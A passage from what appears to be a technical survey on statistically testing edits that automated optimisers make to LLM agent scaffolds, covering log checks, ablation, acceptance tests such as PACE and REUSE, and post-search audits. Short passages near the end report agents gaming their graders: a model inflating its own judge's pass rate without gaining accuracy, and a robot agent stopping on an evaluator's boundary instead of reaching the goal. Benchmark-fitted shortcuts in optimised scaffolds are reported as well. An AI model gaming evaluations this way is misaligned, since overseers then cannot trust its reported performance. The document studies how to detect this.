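tokens, so longer traces leave room for fewer tasks. From the TBLite results, they set $L$ to about two-thirds of $d/u$. This gave 8 steps on TBLite and 51 on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. On DeepSWE the rule came within 0.8 points of the best of three tested settings at every budget. In the other direction it did less well, and at one budget its choice scored 44.1% when a longer trace scored 62.6%. Showing the longest trace was the best choice in only two of the ten comparisons.

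### Checking the logs

An engineer can test an explanation in several ways. The one that takes the least compute is to look for traces of the edit in rollouts already run. Added text should appear in the model's inputs, and added code can write a line to the log whenever it runs. An edit that leaves no trace can't have raised the score in the way the proposer claims, as the search of 517 requests in Balatro showed.

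The edit should also take effect in the right situations. If it adds a warning about face cards, an engineer would pick out the shop visits where the deck relied on face cards, then check that the warning appeared there and not elsewhere. The engineer can do this before running any games, because the scaffold can build its prompts from saved game states without calling the model.

This check would have ruled out many of the proposals in Treude and Baltes's study. The agent proposed 38 automatic checks, but 28 could never have reported a failure in the sessions because they needed missing tools or ran only when the agent committed its code, which it never did.

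An active edit may still be useless. Treude and Baltes tested 12 changes on later bugs from the same projects, with five sessions using the change and five without it. In seven of their 13 comparisons, the problem the change was meant to solve occurred in most of the sessions without it. The agent consulted the new material in all seven, but the unwanted action disappeared in only two and became no less common in four. Several of the unsuccessful changes were lists of already-failing tests, and the agent ran into failures they didn't include.

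One such list, which told the agent to treat any unlisted failure as the result of its own edits, slowed work on an unrelated bug. Four of five sessions stopped to compare the edited code with the original, which no session had done without the list, and the median time rose from 82 to 245 seconds.

Logs can also show where an edit stops working. Lin and colleagues' optimiser added middleware that warned the agent about risky shortcuts. On some tasks the correct warning appeared after the tool's output, but the agent ignored it. The proposer moved the warnings into the next prompt, and several of these tasks then passed. On another task, the agent had twice produced a correct image and then deleted it while tidying up. A new guard in the shell tool blocked the deletion, and both rollouts passed. With two rollouts per task, the scores alone would be weak evidence, but the log shows that the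 guard blocked the action that had caused the failure.

A change in behaviour can be much easier to detect than a change in score. In the SymPy test, the agent's first command was wrong in all five sessions without the file and in none of the five with it. If the file had no effect, a split this clear in its favour would occur once in 252 times. The number of bugs fixed differed by at most one session in every test, which is almost no evidence either way. But changing a behaviour helps only if that behaviour was causing failures. The Balatro agent, for example, learned to save money but got no further in the game.

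### Removing the edit and rerunning

The next check is to remove only the edit and run both versions again. If the score falls by more than noise could cause, the edit was helping in that scaffold on those tasks.

The versions with and without the edit both need fresh scores. In the earlier example with 40 tasks and 20 useless candidates, the winner's stored score was about 15 points too high. If that score were compared with a new run, removing any edit would seem to lower the score by about 15 points, even if the edit had never run. Rescoring both versions is expensive when the effect is small. Detecting a difference of 2.33 rounds in Balatro takes about 70 games per version, or roughly $300 for both.

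Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, used removal to examine 25 runs of three optimisers, including Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering. An analysis agent looked for shortcuts in the final scaffold, such as stored answers or rules fitted to the benchmark, and disabled them. A human reviewed its choices. The researchers also gave the starting scaffold as much computation as the final one used. Write $H_0$ for the starting scaffold, $H_0^{+}$ for the same scaffold with extra computation, $H$ for the final scaffold and $H^{-}$ for the final scaffold without the shortcuts. The gain then splits into three parts:

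$$\hat J(H) - \hat J(H_0) = \underbrace{\hat J(H) - \hat J(H^{-})}_{\text{shortcuts}} + \underbrace{\hat J(H_0^{+}) - \hat J(H_0)}_{\text{computation}} + \underbrace{\hat J(H^{-}) - \hat J(H_0^{+})}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

In the 21 runs with a statistically significant gain, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. With Claude Opus 4.8, Agentic Harness Engineering gained 48.6 points on LiveMath, all of which depended on shortcuts. Three-quarters of its gain on CREATE, a test of creative associations, came from extra computation. It gained nothing on SWE-bench Verified.

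The remainder is only an upper limit on the useful improvement, because the analysis agent can miss shortcuts. Ding and colleagues found no contribution from shortcuts or computation in two Meta-Harness runs on SWE-bench Verified, yet the final scaffold did worse than the starting one on held-out tasks.

Removing an edit can also make a useful edit look useless. If two edits both make the agent recheck its work, removing either one may leave the score unchanged because the other still triggers the recheck. But if later code depends on the removed edit, the scaffold may crash, which would make the edit look far more valuable than it is.

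### Testing changes one at a time

If a candidate contains several changes, an engineer can test each one by adding it alone to the old scaffold. Five changes require six versions, including the unchanged scaffold. Running 70 Balatro games on each version costs about $900 in total. This test measures each change alone, so it can miss a pair that works only in combination.

Testing two changes in all four combinations takes fewer games than testing each change separately, and it also measures their interaction. With 35 games per combination, 70 of the 140 games include the first change and 70 don't, and the same is true of the second. If the changes don't interact, this measures both effects as precisely as separate tests with 70 games per version, which would take 210 games. The standard error of the interaction is twice as large as that of each effect, so a small interaction would still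 be easy to miss.

### Comparing with an inert edit

An engineer can also test an edit that should do nothing, such as a comment in the code or a warning that can never appear. They can rebuild prompts from saved states to check that the edit leaves the model's input unchanged. If it does, any difference in score must come from chance or from something else that changed between the runs.

Ravichandran and colleagues made a comparison of this kind by accident when GEPA returned their retail tools unchanged. Without that comparison, an engineer might have blamed a new tool for a similar rise in cost.

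One inert edit gives only one result, but running 20 through the same search shows how large a gain the optimiser can report when no edit helps. In Balatro this would cost another $128, as much as the original search. Testing on new tasks is still necessary, because the booking agent's direct-flight rule would easily beat inert edits on the development set and still fail on new requests.

If an edit adds text to the prompt, another test is to replace that text with irrelevant text of the same length. This helps show whether the advice itself helped or any extra text would have had the same effect, which a comparison with an inert edit can't show. If the irrelevant text raises the score just as much, the proposer's explanation is probably wrong, even though the gain may be real.

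## Statistical tests for accepting an edit

An optimiser running unattended needs a rule for accepting or rejecting each candidate edit. Greedy acceptance is the most lenient. Stricter rules based on statistical tests sharply reduce false acceptances, but they also reject most real improvements when edits can be tested on only a few tasks, as with long-horizon agents.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

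Suppose an optimiser runs the incumbent and the candidate once each on the same $n = 100$ tasks. Only the discordant pairs, the tasks that one version passes and the other fails, give evidence about which version is better. If the candidate alone passes $b$ tasks (its wins) and the incumbent alone passes $c$ (the candidate's losses), the measured gain in pass rate is $(b-c)/n$.

If the two versions are equally good, each discordant pair is like the flip of a fair coin. The exact form of McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, gives the chance of at least $b$ heads in $b+c$ flips:

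$$p = \Pr\big[\text{Bin}(b+c, \tfrac12) \ge b\big].$$

Tran, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Measure First, Then Allocate*, apply this test to scaffold edits. In their example, the candidate has 12 wins and 4 losses on 100 tasks, a gain of 8 points with $p = 0.038$, so it passes at the 5% level.

Greedy acceptance keeps any edit with more wins than losses, so when there is no tie, it keeps an edit with no effect half of the time. Tran and colleagues tested this with 1,440 edits that left true performance unchanged, and greedy acceptance kept 43.3% of them.

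The exact test needs at least five discordant pairs to accept an edit at the 5% level, because four wins out of four happen by chance one time in 16. In the Balatro search, a candidate that got further than the incumbent on all three development seeds would still have failed the test, because that happens by chance one time in eight.

An optimiser can save rollouts by stopping once the remaining tasks can't change the decision. Tran and colleagues use this rule. For example, if a candidate has two wins and no losses with two tasks left, it can reach at most four wins out of four, which still isn't significant at the 5% level, so the optimiser can reject it immediately. Checking the p-value after each task and stopping the first time it falls below 5% would instead give a useless edit many chances to pass.

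In controlled experiments by Tran and colleagues, where the optimiser edited the function names shown to four models, the exact test recovered more of the lost performance than the rival rules in 18 of 21 matched searches. It did worse in live runs with tool-using agents, where they hid some of the agent's tool names to leave room for improvement. With 40% hidden, the existing acceptance rule kept three edits, all good, and raised the agent's score to 0.2812, almost exactly its level with every name visible. The exact test kept two good edits and reached 0.2703, using 4,008 rollouts compared with 1,920 for the existing rule. With 10% hidden, the existing rule kept two good edits and one bad one, while the exact test kept none and finished with a slightly lower score.

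Many agents earn graded scores, such as the round reached in Balatro, so the optimiser can test the average per-task difference between the candidate and the incumbent. *Raven* (2026) does this with a statistic like the paired t-statistic. It first rejects any candidate whose new code never ran, which would probably have caught Balatro's face-card warning. But it takes the incumbent's scores from an earlier log, so any luck that helped the incumbent win remains in the comparison. *KPHarness* (2026), an optimiser for agents that play long games, also compares paired scores and acknowledges that reusing the same evaluation data requires further statistical control.

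### PACE: testing by betting

An ordinary test fixes the number of tasks in advance. With too few tasks it misses real gains, and with too many it wastes rollouts on candidates that are obviously good or bad. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) uses a test that remains valid however often the optimiser checks it.

The test works like a gambler betting that the candidate is better. The gambler starts with wealth $E = 1$ and stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of it on each discordant pair. With $w = 1$ for a win and $w = 0$ for a loss, the update is

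$$E \leftarrow E\,\big(1 + \lambda(2w - 1)\big).$$

The optimiser accepts the candidate as soon as $E \ge 1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen error level, and rejects it if the tasks run out first. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$.

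Shawn uses $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. Each win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, each loss halves it, and the candidate needs a wealth of 20. Seven straight wins give 17.1 and eight give 25.6, so eight are enough. A candidate with 12 wins and 3 losses has a wealth of

$$1.5^{12} \times 0.5^{3} \approx 16.2,$$

which is too little, unless it passed 20 earlier in the sequence. A thirteenth win would bring it to 24.3. The exact test would have accepted 12 wins and 3 losses, with $p = 0.018$, if the optimiser had fixed the number of tasks beforehand. The difference is the price of being able to stop at any time.

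A fixed bet of half the wealth also makes the wealth grow over a long sequence only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of its discordant pairs. If two versions disagree on 30% of tasks and the candidate wins 60% of those disagreements, it is truly 6 points better, but its wealth tends to shrink as the test goes on. Running more tasks doesn't solve this problem. A bet of 20% of the wealth would suit that candidate, but it would need roughly 150 discordant pairs, or 500 tasks, to pass.

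#### Experiments with small models

Shawn tested the rule on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Another language model edited their prompts for school maths problems, and the optimiser scored each edit on 40 development questions. A further 120 questions served only to check its decisions.

In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large, known improvement. Greedy acceptance kept 3.0 to 3.4 edits per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no gain on the check questions. PACE kept only the real improvement in all five runs with each model. With the 1.5B model, both rules gained 57 points. With the 3B model, PACE gained 74 points on average and greedy acceptance gained 54, but the results of greedy acceptance varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance. PACE also evaluated prompts on about 18% fewer questions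 because it stopped early.

An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well here, so PACE's advantage over greedy acceptance came from requiring evidence at all rather than from its betting method. When Shawn made the planted instruction milder, leaving a true gain of about 18 points, greedy acceptance captured all of it and PACE captured 14 points.

In a second experiment, the models answered at temperature 0.7 and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run, and the check classed 72% to 100% of them as false acceptances. PACE kept fewer than one edit per run. Under greedy acceptance, the smallest model lost 4.9 points, while the 3B model lost nothing even though the check classed all of its accepted edits as false acceptances. Results were similar on an arithmetic task and a science question task, where greedy acceptance kept 12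 to 16 edits per run.

The evidence for the number of acceptances is convincing, but the share of false ones is less certain. This experiment had three runs per model, and the check used temperature 0, although the agent ran at 0.7. Temperature alone can change an agent's success rate, so a check at 0 can give a wrong estimate of an edit's effect at 0.7. With 120 questions, the check also can't reliably distinguish a gain of one point from no gain, and it counts an edit that shows no change as a false acceptance. All the models came from one family, and none of the experiments involved an agent with tools.

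PACE limits the error for each candidate separately. At the 5% level, a search that tests 100 useless candidates could still accept five of them on average. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) instead sets one error budget for the whole search and gives each new edit a smaller share of it than the last.

### REUSE: one error budget for the whole search

Sun and colleagues designed REUSE to control three sources of false acceptance: reused tasks, batch selection and repeated testing. An error budget alone does not solve the problem of reused tasks.

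REUSE first limits what the proposer can learn. The optimiser judges candidates on a reserved set of tasks and shows the proposer only which candidate, if any, it accepted. The proposer gets no scores or traces from those tasks, though it can freely study a separate development set. The reserved tasks can therefore influence later candidates only through the sequence of decisions.

There are few enough of these sequences to count. If the optimiser tests $K$ candidates per round and has accepted $p$ edits before round $t$, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ ways in which that could have happened. REUSE divides its total error level $\alpha$ among all of them, so each candidate in round $t$ gets

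$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1) \times (p+1)(p+2) \times K^{p+1} \times \binom{t-1}{p}}.$$

The first two factors in the denominator shrink the shares as the numbers of rounds and acceptances grow, so the shares sum to at most $\alpha$ however long the search runs.

By default, half of $\delta_{t,p}$ goes to the exact test on discordant pairs and the other half to a lower bound on the size of the gain. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every edit accepted during the search is then a real improvement.

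Suppose $\alpha$ is 5% and there are two candidates per round. In round 1 each candidate gets $0.05 \times \frac12 \times \frac12 \div 2 = 0.00625$, half of which is about 0.0031. Eight straight wins have a chance of 1 in 256, or 0.0039, and fail. Nine have a chance of 1 in 512 and pass. In round 10, after one acceptance, each candidate gets

$$\frac{0.05}{110 \times 6 \times 9 \times 4} \approx 0.0000021,$$

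and half of that requires twenty straight wins. The table compares this with the other rules.

| Rule | Straight wins needed |
|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 1 |
| Exact test at 5% | 5 |
| PACE at 5% | 8 |
| Exact test, with 5% split evenly over 20 candidates | 9 |
| REUSE, round 1, two candidates | 9 |
| REUSE, round 10 after one acceptance, two candidates | 20 |

#### The Covertype experiment

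Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed up to eight changes per round to a machine-learning program, for 200 rounds. They ran each rule with 30 seeds and an evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples, and measured true gains on another 50,000 examples. The first two rules in the table are forms of greedy acceptance. One always edits the incumbent, and the other edits one of the four best versions so far, chosen at random.

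| Rule | False acceptances, 2,000 examples | Final gain, 2,000 examples | False acceptances, 10,000 examples | Final gain, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, editing the incumbent | 75 of 390 | 7.04 points | 71 of 426 | 7.19 points |
| Greedy, editing one of the best four | 89 of 429 | 6.72 points | 59 of 410 | 6.85 points |
| Paired test at 5% per candidate | 4 of 193 | 6.45 points | 3 of 243 | 7.23 points |
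| Paired test, 5% split over all candidates | 0 of 38 | 2.35 points | 0 of 194 | 6.90 points |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 points | 0 of 177 | 7.19 points |

The highest rate of false acceptances was 20.7%, while REUSE made none. The first greedy rule still performed as well as REUSE by the end, so its false acceptances did little lasting harm. Most were probably small, and later improvements could make up for them.

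Unlike the other rules, REUSE also screened candidates on a development set of 20,000 examples and submitted only promising ones to the real test. In a follow-up with ten new seeds, it made about four such tests per run. The round number in the formula counts only these tests, so the error budget stayed fairly large. A version that Sun and colleagues ran with one candidate tested in every round accepted only 1.0 edit per run with 2,000 examples, fewer than the 1.3 of the evenly split test. REUSE's large lead over that test therefore seems to come mainly from the screening, not from how it divides the budget.

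An optimiser for long-horizon agents can't screen candidates on 20,000 tasks. It would also have to hide the reserved tasks' traces from the proposer, but Meta-Harness worked much better when its proposer could read traces, so the engineer would need one set of tasks to learn from and another to judge by. An agent's rollouts also vary, a difficulty that Covertype avoids because a fitted program gives the same prediction every time.

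#### The smallest gain REUSE can detect

Sun and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest true gain that REUSE can reliably detect. If two versions disagree on a share $d$ of tasks and the reserved set has $n$ tasks, it is

$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}.$$

The most favourable case is the first test of a search with one candidate per round, where $\delta$ is 0.0125. With 50 tasks and 30% disagreement,

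$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 5.08}{50}} \approx 0.25.$$

The edit would have to raise the success rate by about 25 points, and the largest possible gain is 30 points if the two versions disagree on 30% of tasks. With about 15 discordant pairs, the candidate would have to win 13. To detect a gain of 5 points, the optimiser would need about 1,200 tasks. Running both versions on them would cost about $5,200 at $2.13 per rollout, the price of a Balatro game, and later tests would need more.

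### Stricter rules over whole searches

Reducing false acceptances is useful only if the search ends with a better agent. Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules in their prompt experiments. One was the exact test at 5%. Another, select-then-confirm, chooses the best candidate on half of the development set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The third, a Bayes gate, accepts the best candidate only if its measured gain and its estimated true effect, given the results of earlier pilot runs, are both positive.

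The table covers searches with 16 development questions. Each rule had eight runs for each of the four combinations of model and task. A "harmful" edit is one that lowered held-out accuracy.

| Rule | Edits accepted in 32 runs | Harmful edits | Gain, 1.5B on TREC | Gain, 7B on TREC | Gain, 1.5B on Banking77 | Gain, 1.5B on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 69 | 19 | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
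| Exact test | 3 | 0 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 5 | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 |
| Bayes gate | 50 | 15 | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 |

None of the stricter rules beat greedy acceptance overall. Select-then-confirm scored 1.6 points lower on average and the Bayes gate 2.1 points lower, though chance could explain either difference. The exact test accepted no harmful edits, but it accepted only three edits in 32 runs and scored 7.4 and 12.3 points lower on TREC.

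The same kinds of rules had looked better when Hu and Tang replayed single decisions from earlier runs, drawing new questions each time. With 16 questions, greedy acceptance lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, and a Bayes gate did 0.77 points better than greedy acceptance. The gate did better mainly because it accepted fewer edits, 8% compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. About 59% of the edits it accepted were harmful, almost the same share as for greedy acceptance.

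One reason the advantage disappeared in whole searches is that greedy acceptance automatically becomes stricter when an optimiser reuses its questions. The incumbent's lucky score stays on record, and every later candidate has to beat it. When Hu and Tang removed this barrier in three runs by drawing new questions for every batch, greedy acceptance kept 33 edits instead of 16 and gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The experiment was small and exploratory, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

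The barrier may also explain why greedy acceptance looked so much worse in PACE, with 13 to 21 acceptances per run against about two here. Shawn's optimiser probably rescored the incumbent in each round. If it had kept the winning score instead, it would have needed more than half a million useless candidates to accept 13 of them, according to Chen and colleagues' formula.

Strict tests also reject the most important improvements. On TREC, the first rewrite of the one-sentence instruction often brought a large gain, but 16 questions rarely contain enough discordant pairs to prove it. PACE needs at least eight more wins than losses to accept an edit. In Hu and Tang's exploratory searches, a betting test with a variable stake accepted no edits with 16 questions. The planted improvement in PACE was much easier to detect because it was worth 57 points or more and the optimiser had 40 questions.

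With 64 questions, the exact test accepted 28 edits and finished an average of 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, compared with 5.1 points below with 16 questions. Select-then-confirm splits the development set, which makes both the choice and the confirmation noisier. The Bayes gate depends on its pilot runs, and it did worst on GSM8K, which had only one pilot run. In the replays with 16 questions, rules calibrated on a different task still prevented greedy's losses, but the gate calibrated this way did no better than an ordinary exact test.

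Variation between agent rollouts makes strict tests harder to pass and greedy acceptance less reliable. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) applies select-then-confirm to agents. Its optimiser runs the old and new scaffolds twice on each task and compares their traces, then requires a further improvement in a confirmation round with new random seeds. Rerunning the same tasks with new seeds can't detect an edit that helps only on those tasks.

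### Spending rollouts where they matter

The rules so far cover what to do with a candidate's results. An optimiser can also give more rollouts to promising edits than to hopeless ones. Statisticians call the general problem best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines with unknown payouts.

In successive halving, every candidate gets a few rollouts, the worse half drops out, and the survivors get more. Suppose an optimiser has 16 Balatro scaffolds and enough money for 64 games. Dividing the games equally gives each scaffold four. With halving, it could proceed like this:

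1. All 16 scaffolds play one game each.
2. The best eight play two more games each.
3. The best four play four more games each.
4. The last two play eight more games each, and the optimiser keeps the one with the better average.

Each stage uses 16 games, and the two finalists end up with 15 games each. The first stage is the weak point because each scaffold plays only one game. With a standard deviation of five rounds per game, a scaffold that is truly two rounds better than 15 equal rivals would be eliminated at this stage about a third of the time. The winner's average is also still too high, because it includes the games used to select it.

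Racing is a related method that drops a candidate as soon as it has fallen clearly behind. *CAPO* (2025) uses racing to optimise prompts, scoring them on successive blocks of examples and stopping early on the poor ones. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) adapts successive halving to choose between software agents on a fixed dollar budget when some tasks cost much more than others.

In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) divide the budget between guiding the search and choosing the final scaffold. Their optimiser scores the first ten candidates on all 300 development questions. It uses those results to find the most informative questions, which are the ones that some candidates answer correctly and others don't. Later candidates answer only 60 questions, most of which are the same for every candidate. After the search,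 successive halving picks the final scaffold, reusing every answer already collected.

Luo and colleagues checked this design by replaying 24 complete searches. When two candidates' full scores were within 3 points of each other, scoring both on the same 60 informative questions ranked them correctly 73.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for 60 shared random questions and 62.6% for separate random sets. In live searches on four benchmarks, the method usually produced slightly better scaffolds than full scoring, with about half as many evaluations. However, these tests used short tasks at temperature 0. On long tasks, omitting questions that every early candidate fails could hide the first edit that solves one of them.

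Other optimisers decide after each result what to run next. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes how an earlier self-improving coding agent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, does this with Thompson sampling. For each version of the agent, the program draws a random success rate from the range that the version's results make plausible, then gives the next task to the version with the highest draw. A version with two successes in three attempts has a wide range and often gets another task, while one with 20 in 60 rarely does. *MESH-Harness* (2026) applies a similar idea to combinations of scaffold parts, and uses each result to update the estimates for combinations that resemble the one tested.

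These methods find good candidates with fewer rollouts, but they don't limit false acceptances. If all 16 Balatro scaffolds were equally good, successive halving would still select one as the best.

### Choosing a rule for a given budget

A strict test is worth using when the harm it prevents exceeds the improvements it rejects, which depends on the proposer and the number of tasks. The table gives the average change in the agent's true success rate per candidate. It assumes that the optimiser tests one candidate at a time on new tasks, that the candidate and the current version get different results on 30% of them, and that the noise is normally distributed.

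| Proposals | Tasks | Greedy acceptance | Paired test at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% help by 5 points, 70% harm by 2 | 50 | +0.55 | +0.20 |
| 30% help by 5 points, 70% harm by 2 | 400 | +1.12 | +0.85 |
| 10% help by 5 points, 90% harm by 5 | 50 | −0.80 | +0.03 |
| 10% help by 5 points, 90% harm by 5 | 400 | +0.33 | +0.28 |

With the better proposer and 50 tasks, the strict test accepts only 16% of the helpful edits, and missing the rest hurts the agent more than blocking harmful edits helps it. With the worse proposer, greedy acceptance damages the agent. The strict test prevents this by rejecting almost every edit, so stopping the search would work about as well. With 400 tasks, the choice of rule matters much less.

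Proposed edits tend to get worse as a search goes on, so a lenient acceptance rule suits the first few rounds and a stricter one suits later rounds.

With ten tasks or fewer, no rule for accepting individual edits works well. *Scale and Selection* (2026) used greedy acceptance for 30 rounds on agents that control robots through a visual interface. With five training tasks, success on those tasks rose from 20% to 40%, but the final scaffold scored 47% on held-out tasks, against 51% for the original. With ten, training success rose from 30% to 70%, and the final scaffold scored 54% on held-out tasks. Each held-out score comes from 100 rollouts, so neither final scaffold differs clearly from the original. Accepting every edit did even worse, with performance declining within ten rounds. An engineer with so few tasks would do better to check in the logs that each edit works and save most of the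 rollouts for one final comparison.

With about 50 tasks, a paired test at the 5% level can reliably detect only gains of around 20 points. The optimiser can still use greedy acceptance or successive halving to find candidates, as long as nobody treats an accepted edit as proven. A single paired test of the final scaffold against the original on new tasks needs no correction for the number of edits tried. Detecting a 10-point gain takes about 185 tasks, which would cost roughly $790 at Balatro's price per rollout.

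Testing every edit is practical when there are several hundred tasks that take little compute to run. PACE suits searches in which some edits have large effects, because it can accept those edits early. REUSE suits an engineer who needs a guarantee for the whole search and can hide a large set of tasks from the proposer. This guarantee matters most when a bad edit could do serious damage, for example by changing how the booking agent handles payments.

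When a test rejects an edit that would have helped, the optimiser loses the edit's own gain, and the proposer loses the chance to build on it. If the optimiser records the rejection as evidence that the idea failed, the proposer may never try it again. The optimiser can reduce this loss by recording the edit as unproven, along with its wins and losses. With PACE, it can also resume the test from the same wealth when more tasks become available.

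## Estimating the real gain after the search

A strict acceptance rule can keep bad edits out of a scaffold, but the final version's development score may still overstate its real performance. Measuring what a search achieved requires new rollouts after it has finished. Four measurements are useful for different questions. The table gives their rough costs for the Balatro search, at $2.13 per game and excluding the proposer.

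| Measurement | Question it answers | Cost in Balatro |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh audit of the starting and final versions on unused tasks | Is this scaffold better than the one it replaced? | $273 for 64 seeds |
| Null control, the same loop with edits that can't help | How large a gain would the loop report by luck? | $128 per search |
| Rerun of the whole loop | Would the optimiser find a gain again? | $264, including an audit of the new final version |
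| Baseline with the same budget | Would the money have done as much without the optimiser? | $264, including an audit |

### A fresh audit

Hu and Tang tested small audits on 151 of their prompt searches, each with 16 development questions. They compared several estimates of each search's gain with its gain on 300 separate held-out questions. The held-out gain averaged 6.2 points. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square error.

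| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development score | 0 | +10.8 points | 15.5 points |
| Development score, shrunk | 0 | +0.7 points | 10.7 points |
| Audit with 16 questions | 32 | 0.0 points | 10.7 points |
| Audit with 64 questions | 128 | 0.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Audit with 128 questions | 256 | −0.1 points | 4.4 points |

Scoring both prompts on 64 unused questions took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 used in the search. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as the average gain.

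Part of that error comes from the 300 comparison questions. The audit rows are consistent with a standard deviation of about 41 points per question, so a 64-question audit has a standard error of $41/\sqrt{64} \approx 5.1$ points on its own. Detecting a gain of 6.2 points at the usual 80% power would take about 350 questions, and detecting a gain of 3 points would take about 1,500.

The shrunk estimate needs no new questions. It applies the shrinkage factor, estimated from the loop's own scores, to each accepted edit's lead over its batch. This works on average, but with greedy acceptance the estimate ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high, depending on the model and task. Shrinkage removed too much of the lead on TREC, where the first edits brought large real gains, and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K.

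Small audits help most when the development set is small. With 256 development questions, the development score was 1.8 points too high on average, but its typical error of 4.7 points was still smaller than the 6.7 points of a 64-question audit. Agent searches usually have few development tasks, but auditing them takes a lot of resources. In Balatro, a 64-seed audit would take more than twice the resources of the search.

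The audit tasks also have to differ in content from those used in the search. Hu and Tang split their questions by ID, then found 12 TREC questions with exactly the same text on both sides of the split. In 58 of 144 TREC runs, the optimiser had used at least one of them. The overlap affected at most two of the 600 held-out questions in any run, and removing all 12 did not change the main results. An engineer who audits several final scaffolds and keeps the best has used the audit set for selection, and needs another set to measure the chosen scaffold.

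An audit can considerably change the estimated gain. The Mendel Gödel Machine, which Chen and colleagues discuss, raised its accuracy on 60 coding tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%. The frozen scaffold then gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain different kinds of tasks, so luck and overfitting may not fully explain why the gains were smaller.

### Graders with a shared bias

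Testing on new tasks doesn't remove a bias that the audit's grader shares with the grader used in the search. Chen and colleagues point out that this error can grow with each accepted edit. Suppose the search uses a language-model judge that scores long answers too highly, and each of three accepted edits adds 4 undeserved points by making the agent's answers longer. If the audit's judge has half that bias, the audit will overstate the gain by $3 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 6$ points, however many tasks it uses.

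In one cited study, a model was trained against its own judge. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy against hidden answers stayed at 20% in all three runs. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers.

Automatic checks can be wrong too. In another of their examples, a robot-control loop accepted a change only after it had passed trials in new scenes and a held-out task. The robot never succeeded at the target task in 123 rounds. The evaluator treated a spherical boundary as the goal, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on that boundary.

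To detect a shared bias, an engineer needs a reference whose mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, such as a database lookup or a panel of experts. The comparison should use outputs from the optimised agent, since the search may have found answers that fool the judge in ways the starting agent's answers didn't. If the system's own grader is on the audit panel, the engineer can also recalculate the result without it. When one self-improving system's developers did this, its theorem prover no longer beat a human-engineered one, scoring 4.03 against 4.08.

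### SIREN, a method for shortlists

Some searches end with a shortlist of good candidates, and choosing among them on the audit tasks brings back the winner's curse. Zhang and colleagues designed SIREN for this situation. Ideally, they would like to know

$$\theta(B) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(W, \hat a(B; D))\big],$$

where $\hat a(B; D)$ is the version that a search with budget $B$ returns from development set $D$, and $\mu(W, a)$ is the expected score of version $a$ on a new task $W$. The average covers different development sets, the randomness of the search and new tasks, so measuring it directly would require many searches.

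SIREN estimates something narrower, which is how one finished shortlist would perform on new tasks under a stated rule for choosing from it:

1. The engineer freezes the shortlist and scores every version on tasks that the search never used.
2. SIREN splits these tasks at random into two halves.
3. It uses the scores on one half to give each version a weight. With score $s_k$, version $k$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{s_k/\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ favours the top scorer more strongly.
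4. It computes the weighted average of the versions' scores on the other half.
5. It repeats this for ten random splits and averages the results.

To compute a confidence interval, SIREN estimates how much each task affected the result through both the weights and the final scores. It then randomly reweights the tasks 2,000 times without rerunning the search.

The method assumes the tasks are independent draws from the kind of work the agent will face, and the weights change smoothly with the scores. A rule that always picks the top scorer breaks the second assumption. In simulations with nearly tied candidates, nominal 95% intervals for that rule contained the true value 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for smooth weights.

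Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on prompts for eleven open models, using maths and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The shortlists held six or ten prompts, and each evaluation pool had more than 1,100 questions. The researchers used SIREN's own weighting rule to compute a reference value. The top prompt's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above this reference on average, depending on the subject and optimiser, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it.

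That comparison makes SIREN look better than it is. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\tau = 1$, a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%. SIREN's figure is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, which is lower than the top score. When the researchers compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average error was 0.22 points for the top score and 0.24 for SIREN. Luck had little effect on the choice because there were so many fresh questions and so few candidates.

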